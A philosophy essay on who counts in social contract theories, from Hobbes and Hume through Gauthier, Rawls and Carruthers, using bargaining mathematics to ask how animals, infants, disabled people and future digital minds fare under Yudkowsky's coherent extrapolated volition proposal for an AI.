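# Who counts in a contract among humans: beings who cannot reciprocate, and AI that aggregates human values

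## Contracts, bargains and the difference between having a say and being owed something

Contract theories of morality derive what people owe one another from an agreement they have made or would make under suitable conditions. The tradition runs from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century through Rousseau and Kant to John Rawls and David Gauthier in the twentieth. These theories have long had difficulty with beings that cannot take part in an agreement, such as animals, infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. If duties come from the contract, it isn't obvious that anyone owes these beings anything. The same difficulty arises for the proposal that a very powerful AI should carry out whatever humans would agree on if they were wiser and better informed.

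Suppose someone builds an AI that works out what every human now alive would want after long and well-informed reflection, finds what they would agree on, and does that. The result matters a good deal for a pig on a farm, a six-month-old infant, and a digital mind, meaning a conscious program that somebody will write in the world the AI brings about. Which of them has a say in the agreement, and which of them is owed anything?

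The infant is a living human, so the AI includes it, though it is hard to know what an infant's considered wishes would be. The pig is not human and the digital mind does not exist yet, so neither has a say. This does not settle what humans owe them, and the agreement might abolish pig farming or make it cheaper.

A *party* is someone whose agreement or preferences fix the terms of the contract, or the goals of the AI. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. An adult signing a lease is both, and a gravel pit is neither. If the pig's suffering matters in itself, the pig is a moral patient but not a party, because it has no part in making the agreement that affects it. Something can also be a party without being a moral patient. A company that signs a supply contract helps to fix the terms, yet few people think its interests matter apart from those of the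 people in it. A trading program without any experiences could be in the same position if it controlled something that others wanted.

A strict follower of Hobbes would object to this scheme, because on his view no moral duties exist before the agreement, and a being outside it has no claims unless the parties create some. If Jane kicks Bob's dog, we could say that she wrongs Bob, who is fond of the dog, or that she wrongs the dog itself. The dog has *moral standing* only in the second case, since the term means that others owe it duties directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the philosopher Andrew Cohen's argument that a contract can create such standing. Bob refuses to deal with Jane unless she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko, and once she agrees, she owes them to Rosko himself. Rosko has no say in the agreement, and he gains standing only because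 Bob cared about him and had something to offer Jane.

### Two families of contract theory

Contractarianism is the Hobbesian family of social contract theories. Its agents pursue their own interests, and they accept moral rules because each of them does better with the rules than without. Contractarians deliberately assume very little goodwill, because if morality benefits even people who care nothing for one another, nobody needs a prior moral premise to justify it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each party must benefit from the inclusion of all the others, so a candidate must be able to contribute something, or at least to make trouble if left out. Critics have long complained that this requirement threatens to exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

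Contractualists, the Kantian family, start from a moral premise, the equal status of persons, and look for principles that one can justify to each of them. (Some writers use "contractualism" for both families.) In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that if a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I cannot reasonably reject it. My bargaining power does not affect the comparison. Rawls instead secures impartiality by having his parties choose principles behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society or their own traits, so that even a selfish chooser has to look out for everyone. Neither approach automatically helps the pig, because the usual contractualist ground for equal status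 is the capacity for rational, autonomous agency, which pigs lack and which a six-month-old has at most in prospect.

Rawls and the contractarians both draw on David Hume's idea that rules of justice have a point only under certain conditions, which Rawls called the *circumstances of justice*. They include self-interest, the ability to gain from dealing with others, and moderate scarcity. With plenty for all, nobody needs rules about who gets what, and in a desperate famine no rule can make cooperation worthwhile. Hume and Rawls also include a rough equality of power, since a group strong enough to take what it likes has no need to negotiate. The pig falls far short of this last condition, because even if it and the farmer might both gain from some arrangement, the farmer doesn't have to ask. Much of the dispute over contract theories is about whether to conclude that justice does not extend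 to pigs, or that the conditions under which people find rules useful are a poor guide to whom they have duties.

### What a bargaining problem is

Many contractarians model the contract as a bargain, and the mathematics of bargaining shows where anyone who is not a party gets left out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, less than ten years after the founding text of game theory appeared, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite argued in a lecture that many questions of distributive justice have the structure of a bargaining problem.

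Such a problem starts with a set of feasible outcomes, which are the deals open to the parties. Each deal gives each party a utility, a number representing how strongly that party prefers it. The problem also has a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. A party's gain from a deal is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point, and no party has a selfish reason to sign a deal that gives it a negative gain. Usually many deals would benefit everyone, but some favour one party and some another, and the problem is to choose one of them.

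Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did it by laying down conditions for two rational bargainers of equal skill. They should not settle on a deal when another would be better for both. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they should gain equally. If they would choose some deal from a long menu, they should still choose it after someone strikes other deals off the menu. And because utility has no natural zero or unit, the answer should not change when one person's numbers are rescaled. Only one rule satisfies all of this. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal, choose the one that maximises

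(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the deal and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point. Nash set d₁ and d₂ to zero for convenience. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, keeps the status quo as a separate point, which corresponds to the form given here. With more parties the product simply has more factors, one (uᵢ − dᵢ) for each party i.

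Using the product means that the choice of deal doesn't depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured. Doubling all of one person's utilities doubles every product, so the same deal still comes out on top, whereas a sum would give more weight to the person with the bigger numbers. In Nash's own example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter nine small possessions. The winning swap leaves Bill up 12 and Jack up 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also gave Jack his box, the gains would be 8 and 6, for a product of only 48. The gains of 12 and 5 don't show that Bill did better than Jack, because they are on different scales.

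Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, can earn 100 a year by running a pig farm together. Alone, Ana can earn 20 from barley and Ben nothing. Assume for now that each cares only about income and values every unit of it equally. If Ana takes x, Ben takes 100 − x, and the Nash product is (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest when x is 60. Ana gets 60 and Ben 40, so each is 40 better off than without the deal, and the product is 1,600. An even split would give 30 × 50, or 1,500. In this case, then, the rule gives them equal gains but unequal incomes. Ana would have got only 50 if she had nothing to fall back on, so being able to grow barley earns her an extra 10 even though she never grows it.

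Suppose the farmers can now choose how to keep the pigs. Crowded sheds bring in 100, and open yards, which are far better for the pigs, bring in 90. With yards, Ana would get 55 and Ben 35, a gain of 35 each and a product of 1,225. The rule picks the sheds, which give a higher product. It would do so whether the sheds made the pigs mildly uncomfortable or tormented them every hour of their lives, because the product multiplies Ana's gain by Ben's and includes no factor for the pigs.

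The pigs' suffering can still count through somebody else's factor, but only as much as it bothers that person. If Ben dislikes the sheds as much as he would dislike losing 15 in income, the sheds are worth only 85 to the pair, and the yards, at 90, win. If his dislike amounts to 5, the sheds are worth 95 and still win. The yards win only if Ben's distaste for the sheds exceeds the 10 units of income lost by choosing the yards.

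Parties also have a protection that the pigs lack. No deal under the Nash rule leaves a party worse off than the disagreement point, but nobody calculates a disagreement point for a pig. Roth showed that a similar condition, that each party must gain from the deal, can replace Nash's efficiency condition without changing the answer. Nash confined his paper to cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Farm animals are in a very different position, since people control their well-being without their consent. Other bargaining rules divide the gains differently. Gauthier's, for instance, minimises the largest relative concession that any bargainer has to make, but it too covers only the bargainers.

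### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI should act on humanity's considered agreement. He begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. To *extrapolate* his volition is to work out what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. The AI should also work out what people would want if they thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred he hopes to outgrow, and would be horrified at the idea without that hatred, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

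The word *coherent* means that the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they don't. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an example. Nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but there may be no agreement at all about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

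Yudkowsky has changed his view of when to attempt coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In 2004 he proposed it as the "initial dynamic" of a safe AI, the process the AI would start from and might later rewrite, but warned that the technical problems could prove too hard. In his later restatement, he advises against making CEV the goal of a first advanced AI. He recommends building a system for limited tasks first and treating CEV as something people might agree in advance to do afterwards.

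CEV also has no fixed rule for combining people's wishes, which matters for analysing it as a bargain. It is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, but he thought the idea did not depend on exact rules. Arbital mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates spend limited influence on the questions they care about most. The Nash solution is one of several candidates, and CEV's definition does not require it.

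Choosing a rule would also mean choosing a disagreement point, the outcome if negotiations fail, and a bad choice could be disastrous even for the parties. In Bostrom's original version, a lottery would then make one delegate dictator. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose one person in a hundred would create a Hell for everybody else if made dictator, and Hell is a hundred times as bad as Heaven is good. Even if the other 99 would create Heaven for everyone, an ordinary person's expected result from the lottery is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than nothing. Ordinary people would therefore do better to give the sadists the whole future in exchange for a promise of no Hell.

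A designer must also choose the *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose idealised preferences the AI aggregates. For CEV, it consists of all humans now alive. Arbital explicitly includes very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients whom future medicine could revive. The base leaves out other mammals, the dead and any sapient beings elsewhere in the universe, partly because "everyone alive" is a boundary people could agree on without conflict.

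So the infant is a party even though it could not bargain, which makes CEV more generous to it than a contractarian bargain would be. It is less clear how much the infant benefits. Yudkowsky observed in 2004 that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult human; its parents and genes steer it that way. An AI that extrapolated the infant's wishes in isolation might produce an outcome its parents would find appalling. He preferred a collective process partly for this reason, so the infant still depends on what adults want for it, despite having a full share in the base.

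The pig depends on them entirely, though its exclusion need not be permanent. Under the 2004 text, the extrapolated majority could extend citizenship to chimpanzees at a later round, and presumably it could do the same for pigs. The text also describes beings like the digital mind as possible victims. Yudkowsky imagined that most people might be selfish even after extrapolation, and might vote to let anyone do as they please with their own computers, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The selfish voters would lose nothing under this rule. He called an outcome of this sort "a real possibility" but declined to add a safeguard against it, because he thought that programmers who fixed the result in advance would be taking over the world.

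## Standing only for those who can bargain: Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

For a contractarian, the claim that farmers owe nothing to their pigs follows from an account of why anyone owes anything to anyone. Hobbes (1651) begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* with the rough equality of human beings. Some people are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining forces with others who feel threatened, so everyone has something to fear from everyone else. Two people who want the same field become enemies, and the safest course for each is to strike first. Without a common power to keep them in check, people live in a state of war, in which nobody plants because somebody else may take the crop.

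Equality makes war likely, but it also makes peace worth having. A man who could permanently dominate everyone else would gain little from a truce. Since nobody can, fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life give everyone a reason to look for terms. Hobbes sets out those terms in the next chapter, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*. In the state of war each person has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies, and each should give up that right if the others do the same. If the others refuse, a person has no reason to disarm, because he would only make himself their prey. A contract is a mutual transfer of rights, and injustice consists in going back on a transfer, so nothing anyone does is unjust where no rights have been transferred.

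Hobbes then says that people cannot make a covenant, a contract in which one side has to trust the other to perform later, with animals. A covenant needs acceptance on both sides, and animals don't understand speech, so they can neither accept a right nor hand one over. This argument does not depend on animals being weak. In the next paragraph Hobbes says that people cannot make a covenant with God either, except through revelation or God's deputies on earth, because they cannot otherwise know whether God has accepted.

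Hobbes discusses the relative weakness of animals in a later work, which Eggers (2017) quotes in *Applied ethics*. Hobbes grants that a lion or a bear may be stronger than a single man, but adds that people who band together are stronger than any "unruly Beasts". So even if a lion learned to talk and overcame the obstacle in chapter 14, people would still have no need to make an agreement with it.

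In chapter 26, *Of Civill Lawes*, Hobbes writes that there is no law over children, madmen and "naturall fooles", any more than over beasts. He is talking about whom the law binds, not whom it protects. These people never had the power to make a covenant or to understand its consequences, so nobody can call them just or unjust. He also excuses anyone who, through no fault of his own, had no means of knowing about a particular law. A toddler who takes an apple from a stall commits no theft, but it doesn't follow that the stallholder may beat the toddler, and the sovereign can forbid it by law.

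Eggers finds nothing in Hobbes that would require the sovereign to make such a law. Hobbes left it to the sovereign to decide whether a baby born with severe deformities counts as human. He also gave mothers a natural liberty to raise a newborn or abandon it. A prudent sovereign would protect most children, since the state needs a next generation, but that reason may not extend to a child who will never work or fight.

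### Hume's weak creatures

Animals lack both speech and power, so their case doesn't show which of the two matters more. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined beings who lack only power. They are rational and live among us, but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He concluded that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no rights or property against us.

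Hume's denial of justice to the weak creatures depends on his view that justice originates entirely in its usefulness. He defends this view by changing the circumstances and asking whether the rules would still hold. After a shipwreck, nobody thinks it a crime to grab whatever will keep them afloat, no matter who owned it. Among ordinary people, rules of property prevent fights. Humans who took the weak creatures' food would never face a fight, so a rule against taking it would not benefit the humans.

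Property rules would greatly benefit the creatures. Hume leaves this benefit out because he means usefulness to a society, and he thinks a society needs some degree of equality, which is missing when one side has absolute command and the other obeys. A critic can accept his whole account of how property rules originate and still ask why the creatures' interest in having them should not count.

The denial is also narrower than it sounds today. By "justice" Hume chiefly means rules about property and promises, and his duty of gentle treatment is a real duty. It is unclear from his wording whether this duty gives the creatures moral standing. They have some standing, though no right they could assert, if we owe the gentleness to them, but none if gentleness is only what a humane person would show. Hume is clear that only our compassion would restrain us.

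"This is plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals," Hume adds. Europeans, he says, imagined themselves as far above the Indians as humans are above animals, and treated them accordingly. He evidently thinks they misjudged the size of the gap. If it had been as wide as they imagined, they would have had no reason of justice, by his test, to hold back. He also says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery. Men acting together are strong enough to keep them there, but women can usually break up the alliance by persuasion and charm, so they too gain their rights through a kind of power. Hume did think that the boundaries of justice widen over time, from the family to the society and then to several societies that deal with one another, but only as far as dealings are useful to both sides.

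### Gauthier's bargain

Economists usually take a rational person to be one who maximises her own utility, while morality often requires her to restrain herself. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that this restraint can itself be rational. When everyone maximises directly, the result is often worse for all of them than some alternative, and Gauthier saw morality as the constraints they would agree to in order to reach that alternative.

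Gauthier assumes that the people making the agreement are *non-tuistic* (from the Latin *tu*, "you"), meaning that they take no interest in how things go for those they deal with. He doesn't believe that real people are like this. Eggers explains that Gauthier leaves affection out because its existence is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a further reason, from the philosopher Susan Dimock, that others can exploit people's fellow feeling. For example, women brought up to put others first would settle for too little.

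The assumption of non-tuism matters a good deal for those outside the bargain. On the pig farm, the pigs' suffering could affect the deal only through Ben's distaste for the sheds. If non-tuism rules out only concern for one's fellow bargainers, his distaste could still count. But Eggers takes Gauthier to leave out altruistic desires in general, which would exclude Ben's distaste too.

Suppose that A can produce 2 alone and B can produce 4, and that together they can produce 12. They value every unit equally. Working together gives them a surplus of 6 over what they would produce separately, and they have to decide how to divide it. In Gauthier's procedure each begins with a maximum claim, which is the most that one could get while leaving the other no worse off than without a deal. For A this is 12 − 4, or 8, and for B it is 12 − 2, or 10. They can't both have what they claim, so they must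 make concessions. Gauthier measures each party's concession as a fraction:

(mᵢ − uᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

Here mᵢ is party i's maximum claim, and uᵢ and dᵢ have the same meaning as in the Nash product. The fraction is 0 for someone who gets their maximum claim and 1 for someone who gains nothing from the deal. *Minimax relative concession* selects the deal in which the largest of these fractions is as small as possible.

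If A gets 5 and B gets 7, A's concession is (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) and B's is (10 − 7)/(10 − 4), so each is one half. If they split the 12 evenly, A's falls to a third but B's rises to two thirds, and B can fairly complain that he is giving up twice as large a share of his possible gain as A is. So the rule selects 5 and 7. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) states the same principle in reverse, since the smallest equal concession is also the largest equal relative advantage.

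The Nash rule would also give 5 and 7 here, but the two rules can give different results. Suppose A has nowhere to store more than 5. The Nash solution stays the same, because the limit removes only deals the parties would not have chosen. Under Gauthier's rule, A's maximum claim drops from 8 to 5, and the result moves to 4 for A and 8 for B, with each conceding a third. A party's share under Gauthier's rule therefore depends partly on the most it could have hoped for.

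Having agreed, A and B still need a reason to keep the agreement. Suppose A would get 8 if she cheated while B kept his side, and that without cooperation A gets 2 and B gets 4. If A always does whatever benefits her most at the moment, she will cheat, and anyone who expects this will refuse to deal with her. Gauthier recommends *constrained maximisation*, which means keeping agreements only with people one expects to keep them too. Whether this is better for A than cheating depends on how well people can tell who is honest. If a cheating A passes for honest with probability q, she gets 8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q on average. An honest A whom everyone recognises as honest gets 5. Cheating therefore gets A more on average only if she can fool people more than half the time.

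One objection to this step, which Cook (2015) reports in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, is that free-riding may at some point still be the most rational choice. Eggers points out that Gauthier also has to assume that people can choose their own dispositions, and that being cooperative serves them better than convincingly pretending to be.

### The person who adds nothing

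A third person, C, gets 1 alone and can't help anyone else produce more. If C had an equal claim on the surplus of 6, equal concession would give each of the three a gain of 2. But A and B gain 3 each by dealing only with each other, so neither has a reason to include C on those terms. Cook explains that, for Gauthier, people who cannot contribute to the surplus are not entitled to a share of it. C's maximum claim is then the 1 that C already has, which is also C's disagreement point. C therefore has nothing to concede, and the formula for C's concession gives 0/0.

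Gauthier has another condition that might seem to help, adapted from Locke and usually called the proviso. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints*, quotes it as a prohibition on worsening the situation of others, except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. Without the proviso, someone who had robbed the others beforehand would bargain from a better position, because Gauthier's bargainers choose without a veil of ignorance. Suppose that B's 4 includes 1 that he takes from A every year, and that without the theft each would have 3. An honest bargain would give them 6 each, but the theft changes the terms to 5 for A and 7 for B.

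The proviso gives C little even if it applies. As Lehning stresses, Gauthier forbids making someone worse off but not failing to make them better off. A and B may not take C's 1 and add it to their 12, but they may live on 5 and 7 while C lives on 1. If C had nothing, they could let C starve, since C would have starved without them too.

I doubt that the proviso protects even C's 1. On Cook's account, the proviso is meant to secure willing compliance. Victims of earlier robbery agree out of desperation, and the robber needs threats to hold them to the terms, so B does better in the long run to bargain with A without any gains from robbery. But A and B don't need C's compliance with anything. If the only reason to observe the proviso is that it makes cooperation stable, they have no reason to observe it towards someone with whom they will never cooperate. A contractarian could insist that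 the proviso covers everybody, but would then need a reason for it other than mutual advantage.

On page 268, in a sentence that Eggers quotes, Gauthier says openly that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He seems to assume that children can somehow be included. Peter Stemmer, a German contractarian whom Eggers discusses, also leaves out future generations and gives children only partial protection.

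Gauthier's sentence excludes people whom his argument does not. Many people with congenital disabilities work, trade and keep their agreements, and by his own test they are parties just as A and B are. The test leaves out people who cannot contribute, whatever the cause. He may also have been too ready to exclude animals. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that a contractarian can give many of them enough standing to require decent treatment.

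In 2013 Gauthier revised the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he no longer treats the problem as a bargain between maximisers. Instead, the parties cooperate to reach a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Among these outcomes, they choose the one that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A party's proportionate gain is what it gains from cooperation divided by the most it could have gained.

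This does not seem to change who is included. A and B still get 5 and 7, since each then has half of a possible gain of 6, and C's possible gain is still zero. The parties still act from self-interest. Counting C when testing for Pareto-optimality would not help much either, because an outcome in which A and B keep all 12 is already Pareto-optimal, since nobody can give C more without taking it from A or B.

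### Why accept this result?

Gauthier addresses a sceptic who asks why he should be moral at all, and answers that he will do better by his own standards if he joins the agreement and keeps it. If Gauthier added that C matters too, the sceptic would ask why, and any reply would need a moral premise that the sceptic has already refused to grant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about any moral norm that a contractarian brings in before the contract, since it is then unclear what the agreement adds.

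Giving C a share would also leave A and B with an uncompensated loss. According to Cook, Gauthier objects to utilitarianism because rational people will not willingly comply with rules like that and so have to be forced. The requirement that every party gain is appealing in one way, because it rules out any arrangement among the parties in which one person is merely an instrument for another's satisfaction.

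Most people are nonetheless convinced that C matters. Gauthier keeps his theory and gives up that conviction. Cook disagrees with him, but remarks that how we treat the very poor and the severely disabled may vindicate Gauthier's honesty. I think this shows less than it seems to, because widespread neglect is evidence of how people behave, while Gauthier's theory is meant to establish how they have reason to behave.

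Gauthier's answer to the sceptic is also limited. The philosopher Anita Superson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, objects that he answers only the person who asks "why should I be moral?", and not someone who thinks it enough to act morally without a moral motive or someone who denies that there are moral truths. Even that answer depends on constrained maximisation. If it is sometimes rational to cheat, the theory has left C out without answering the sceptic.

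The obvious objection is that this makes standing depend on power, and Eggers traces the exclusions to that dependence. A morality built on bargaining therefore cannot protect the weak from the strong, which many people regard as one of morality's main purposes.

Contractarians can reply that the bargain was never meant to cover everything people do for one another. A is free to give C 2 of her 5 out of pity, and B may be fond of C. Hobbes calls a transfer of rights that isn't mutual a free gift, and one of the motives he lists for it is the wish to be rid of the pain of compassion. A free gift can create a duty, because someone who has granted a right away must not obstruct the person who received it. But the recipient has to accept the right, and according to Hobbes an animal can't. So if a man gives his cottage to a disabled cousin who understands and accepts the offer, the cousin has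 a claim to it, while the man's dog has no claim to be fed and depends on somebody's willingness to feed it.

How much this reply helps depends on how reliably the strong show compassion when the weak cannot force them to. Hume's own example is discouraging. He says that when Europeans imagined themselves far above the Indians, they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity", and humanity was the only protection he had offered weak creatures.

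## All humans in, animals out: Rawls and Carruthers

In the pig-farm bargain Ana got 60 and Ben 40, because Ana could have grown barley instead. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance she could not insist on those terms, because she would not know whether she was Ana or Ben, and each party would have to choose for everyone. In her 2002 and 2003 lectures, *Beyond the Social Contract*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum quotes Rawls's remark that without this knowledge the parties have no basis for "bargaining in the usual sense".

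The veil of ignorance ought to help the people Gauthier left out, since even a selfish party has to look out for anyone she might turn out to be. But Rawls assumes that the parties are all "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", so a party may turn out to be a farmhand with no savings, but not a woman who will never speak or work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* includes disability among the questions Rawls's simplifications set aside. Nussbaum thinks the problem is more basic than these simplifications and comes from the idea of a contract for mutual advantage among rough equals.

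### Moral personality

In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), Rawls asks which features of human beings entitle them to equal justice. His answer is *moral personality*, which consists of two capacities. The first is the capacity to have a conception of one's own good, in the form of a rational plan of life. The second is the capacity to have a sense of justice, a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice, at least to some minimum degree. Pitcher (2011), in *Problems of Extension in Justice as Fairness*, explains that in Rawls's later writings each party represents a citizen, knows only that the citizen has these two capacities, and tries to secure what she needs to exercise them. A being without these capacities therefore has no representative.

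People differ a great deal in both capacities, but Rawls still bases equality on them because he treats moral personality as a *range property*, which everyone above a minimum has equally. In the same way, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, however near the edge they are. Someone who grasps principles of justice slowly but is above the minimum therefore has the same basic liberties as a brilliant judge. The judge's skill may earn her the benefits of her office, but no extra rights. Rawls contrasts this with theories that try to maximise total satisfaction, under which a difference in people's capacity for satisfaction could justify a difference in their rights.

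A six-month-old has no plan of life and no sense of justice yet. Rawls includes her by counting the capacity for both, whether or not it has developed. He thinks this is needed to match the common conviction that children have basic rights, and that it fits the idea of keeping arbitrary accidents out of the choice of principles. He admits that none of this is "literally argument". He would similarly include people who have temporarily lost the capacity through illness or accident. He writes that those who lack it more or less permanently "may present a difficulty", but he does not examine the difficulty and assumes it would not materially affect his account.

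His reasoning about infants might extend to some of these people. He says that equal justice is owed to anyone who could have taken part in the agreement but for "fortuitous circumstances". A woman whose brain was injured at birth seems to qualify, since she would have had the capacity if the birth had gone well. It is harder to say this of someone who has had a genetic condition since conception. If her genes count as bad luck, a critic can ask why a pig's genes don't count as bad luck too.

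Rawls also claims only that moral personality is sufficient for equal justice, and leaves open whether it is necessary. He thinks the overwhelming majority of humans have it. Even if it were necessary, he thinks it would be unwise to withhold justice from humans who lack it, because "the risk to just institutions would be too great". This would protect a severely disabled woman because excluding her is dangerous for everyone else. Later in the section he leans towards making the capacity necessary. "Those who can give justice are owed justice," he writes, and it seems to him that we need not give strict justice to creatures without that capacity. He is discussing animals there, but his reason would also apply to the disabled woman.

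Rawls still holds that cruelty to animals is wrong, and that their capacity for pleasure and pain imposes duties of compassion and humanity. These duties seem to rest on a fact about the animal, so a pig may well have moral standing on his view. But it doesn't get that standing from the contract, and Rawls doubts that anyone can extend the contract to animals "in a natural way".

In *Political Liberalism* (pp. 20–21), which Nussbaum quotes, Rawls listed four problems that his theory, justice as fairness, finds hard:

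- what we owe to people with disabilities, temporary or permanent, mental or physical
- justice across national boundaries
- what we owe to animals and the rest of nature
- saving for future generations

Rawls thought he could extend his theory to future generations and to other countries. On disability and animals, he wrote, justice as fairness "may fail". Political justice might not cover everything, and these matters might belong to another part of morality. Or they might be matters of justice and his theory might be wrong about them, in which case judging how deep the fault is "must wait until the case itself can be examined". He also allowed that philosophers might lack the ingenuity to see how to extend the theory.

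### Protection through people who care

Rawls could leave the pig to another part of morality because he was offering only a theory of justice. Peter Carruthers wanted a contract theory of morality as a whole, so he could not do the same. In *Contractualism and Animals*, chapter 5 of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992), he argues that only rational agents have direct moral standing, because they choose the rules out of self-interest and have no reason to give rights to other beings. He assumes for the purposes of the chapter that no animals are rational agents. He rejects appointing trustees for animals and hiding from the contracting parties which species they belong to, because he thinks neither fits the contract's purpose, which is to let rational agents live together.

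Scanlon's version of the contract has no veil of ignorance, so its parties know whether they love animals. An animal lover might try to reject any rule that ignores animals. Carruthers replies that if caring deeply were enough to reject a rule, people who care deeply about how others dress, worship or make love could reject rules that let others choose for themselves, and the parties could never agree on anything.

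Carruthers does allow animals some indirect protection. If Jane kills Bob's dog, she violates Bob's property rights, just as she would by burning his car. But this doesn't protect wild animals, or the dog if Bob beats it himself. Carruthers thinks a comparison with old buildings is more promising. If many people care about a beautiful building, its owner may have a duty not to deface it without a strong reason. Many people are also distressed to see an animal suffer, so hurting one without a strong reason violates animal lovers' right to have their concerns taken seriously, though the animal itself, like the building, has no rights.

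More important human interests can override this protection. An owner with nowhere else to live may alter the building to make it habitable, and Carruthers thinks that testing new medicines on animals is arguably acceptable for the same reason. The protection also covers only suffering that is unavoidably public. He grants that cheaper meat and new varieties of shampoo are trivial benefits, but he does not think that animal lovers' feelings rule out factory farming or testing detergents on animals. He would answer objectors as one would answer people upset by somebody's unusual sex life, "If it upsets you, don't think about it". On this view, Ana and Ben may keep animals in crowded sheds as long as the doors stay shut.

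Carruthers sees that this conflicts with what most people believe. They think that torturing a cat, even at home with nobody watching, is wrong because of what it does to the cat. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut on a course out of the solar system, who will never again be in contact with another human. She has with her a cat and the Mona Lisa, which she legitimately owns. When her books and tapes begin to bore her, she could use the painting as a dartboard, or tie the cat to the wall and use that instead. Carruthers is prepared to say that she does nothing wrong in throwing darts at the painting, but he thinks it surely wrong to throw them at the cat. The feelings of animal lovers cannot explain the difference, because nobody will ever find out about either act.

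Now suppose Astrid has brought her grandfather, and he becomes so senile on the journey that he is no longer a rational agent. So far, the theory gives no more reason not to throw darts at him than at the cat. Carruthers regards this as much more serious, and accepts that contractualism is doomed as a moral theory unless it can solve this problem.

### Two arguments for including every human

Babies are the easier case, because what people do to a baby now can harm the rational agent she will become, but this doesn't help the senile grandfather. Rawls also suggested letting the parties choose on behalf of their family lines, which would bring in everyone, since every human descends from rational agents. But Carruthers points out that in Scanlon's version people who know they will never have children might reasonably reject this. He also doesn't think people can secure the grandfather's rights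 by insuring against their own senility, because many say they would rather be killed quickly, and it is doubtful whether the senile person would still be the one who took out the insurance.

The first argument that Carruthers accepts is a slippery slope. No sharp boundary separates a baby from an adult, a slightly dim adult from a severely disabled one, or an ordinary old man from a severely senile one. A theory could still consistently reserve rights for rational agents, or give people more rights the more rational they are, but Carruthers thinks it would be dangerous in the hands of ordinary people. Once they are used to denying some humans rights, unscrupulous people can argue for denying them to others who are rational agents, such as people of low intelligence or those they call sexual deviants. Most people, he says, are not theoretical enough to see through such arguments and need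 rules that are easy to understand. Rational agents would therefore choose to give every human the same basic rights. They need not include animals, because he thinks hardly anyone would take seriously an argument that moved from excluding animals to exterminating a human minority.

Carruthers's second argument concerns social stability. People care about their children as intensely as they care about anything, however young or disabled the children are. If the rules denied standing to the very young, the very old and the severely disabled, many people would be psychologically unable to live by them. Carruthers argues that it would not be enough to protect these humans indirectly, out of respect for those who love them. A child would then have only the protection that a cherished Mercedes has. Suppose your Mercedes blocks the entrance to a mine shaft in which I am trapped, and I would have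 to wait five days for you to move it. My life is not in danger, but I may still wreck the car to get out, and you would have to admit that I acted reasonably. No parent could accept the destruction of a child on those terms. So people could live only with rules that give children rights of their own.

Many societies have practised infanticide and remained stable, which seems to count against both arguments. Carruthers answers that custom and religion held these societies together, whereas modern societies have to defend their rules in open discussion. Almost all the societies that practised infanticide were also close to starvation, and he thinks killing may be permissible when otherwise everyone would die. He also says that letting an infant die when saving it would be ruinous is compatible with its having full standing. But he says it is enough that excluding some humans would be disastrous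 "for us", so his first answer implies that neither argument would give an infant any rights in a stable society whose customs prevented the disaster.

### Rights for other people's sake

The two arguments do give the grandfather more than they give the cat. The rule gives rights to every human, so Astrid violates his rights even though nobody will ever know. Carruthers insists that the grandfather really has these rights, and not just that we should treat him as if he did. For a contractualist, the true moral rules just are the ones that rational agents would choose, so there is no further question about whether he deserves these rights.

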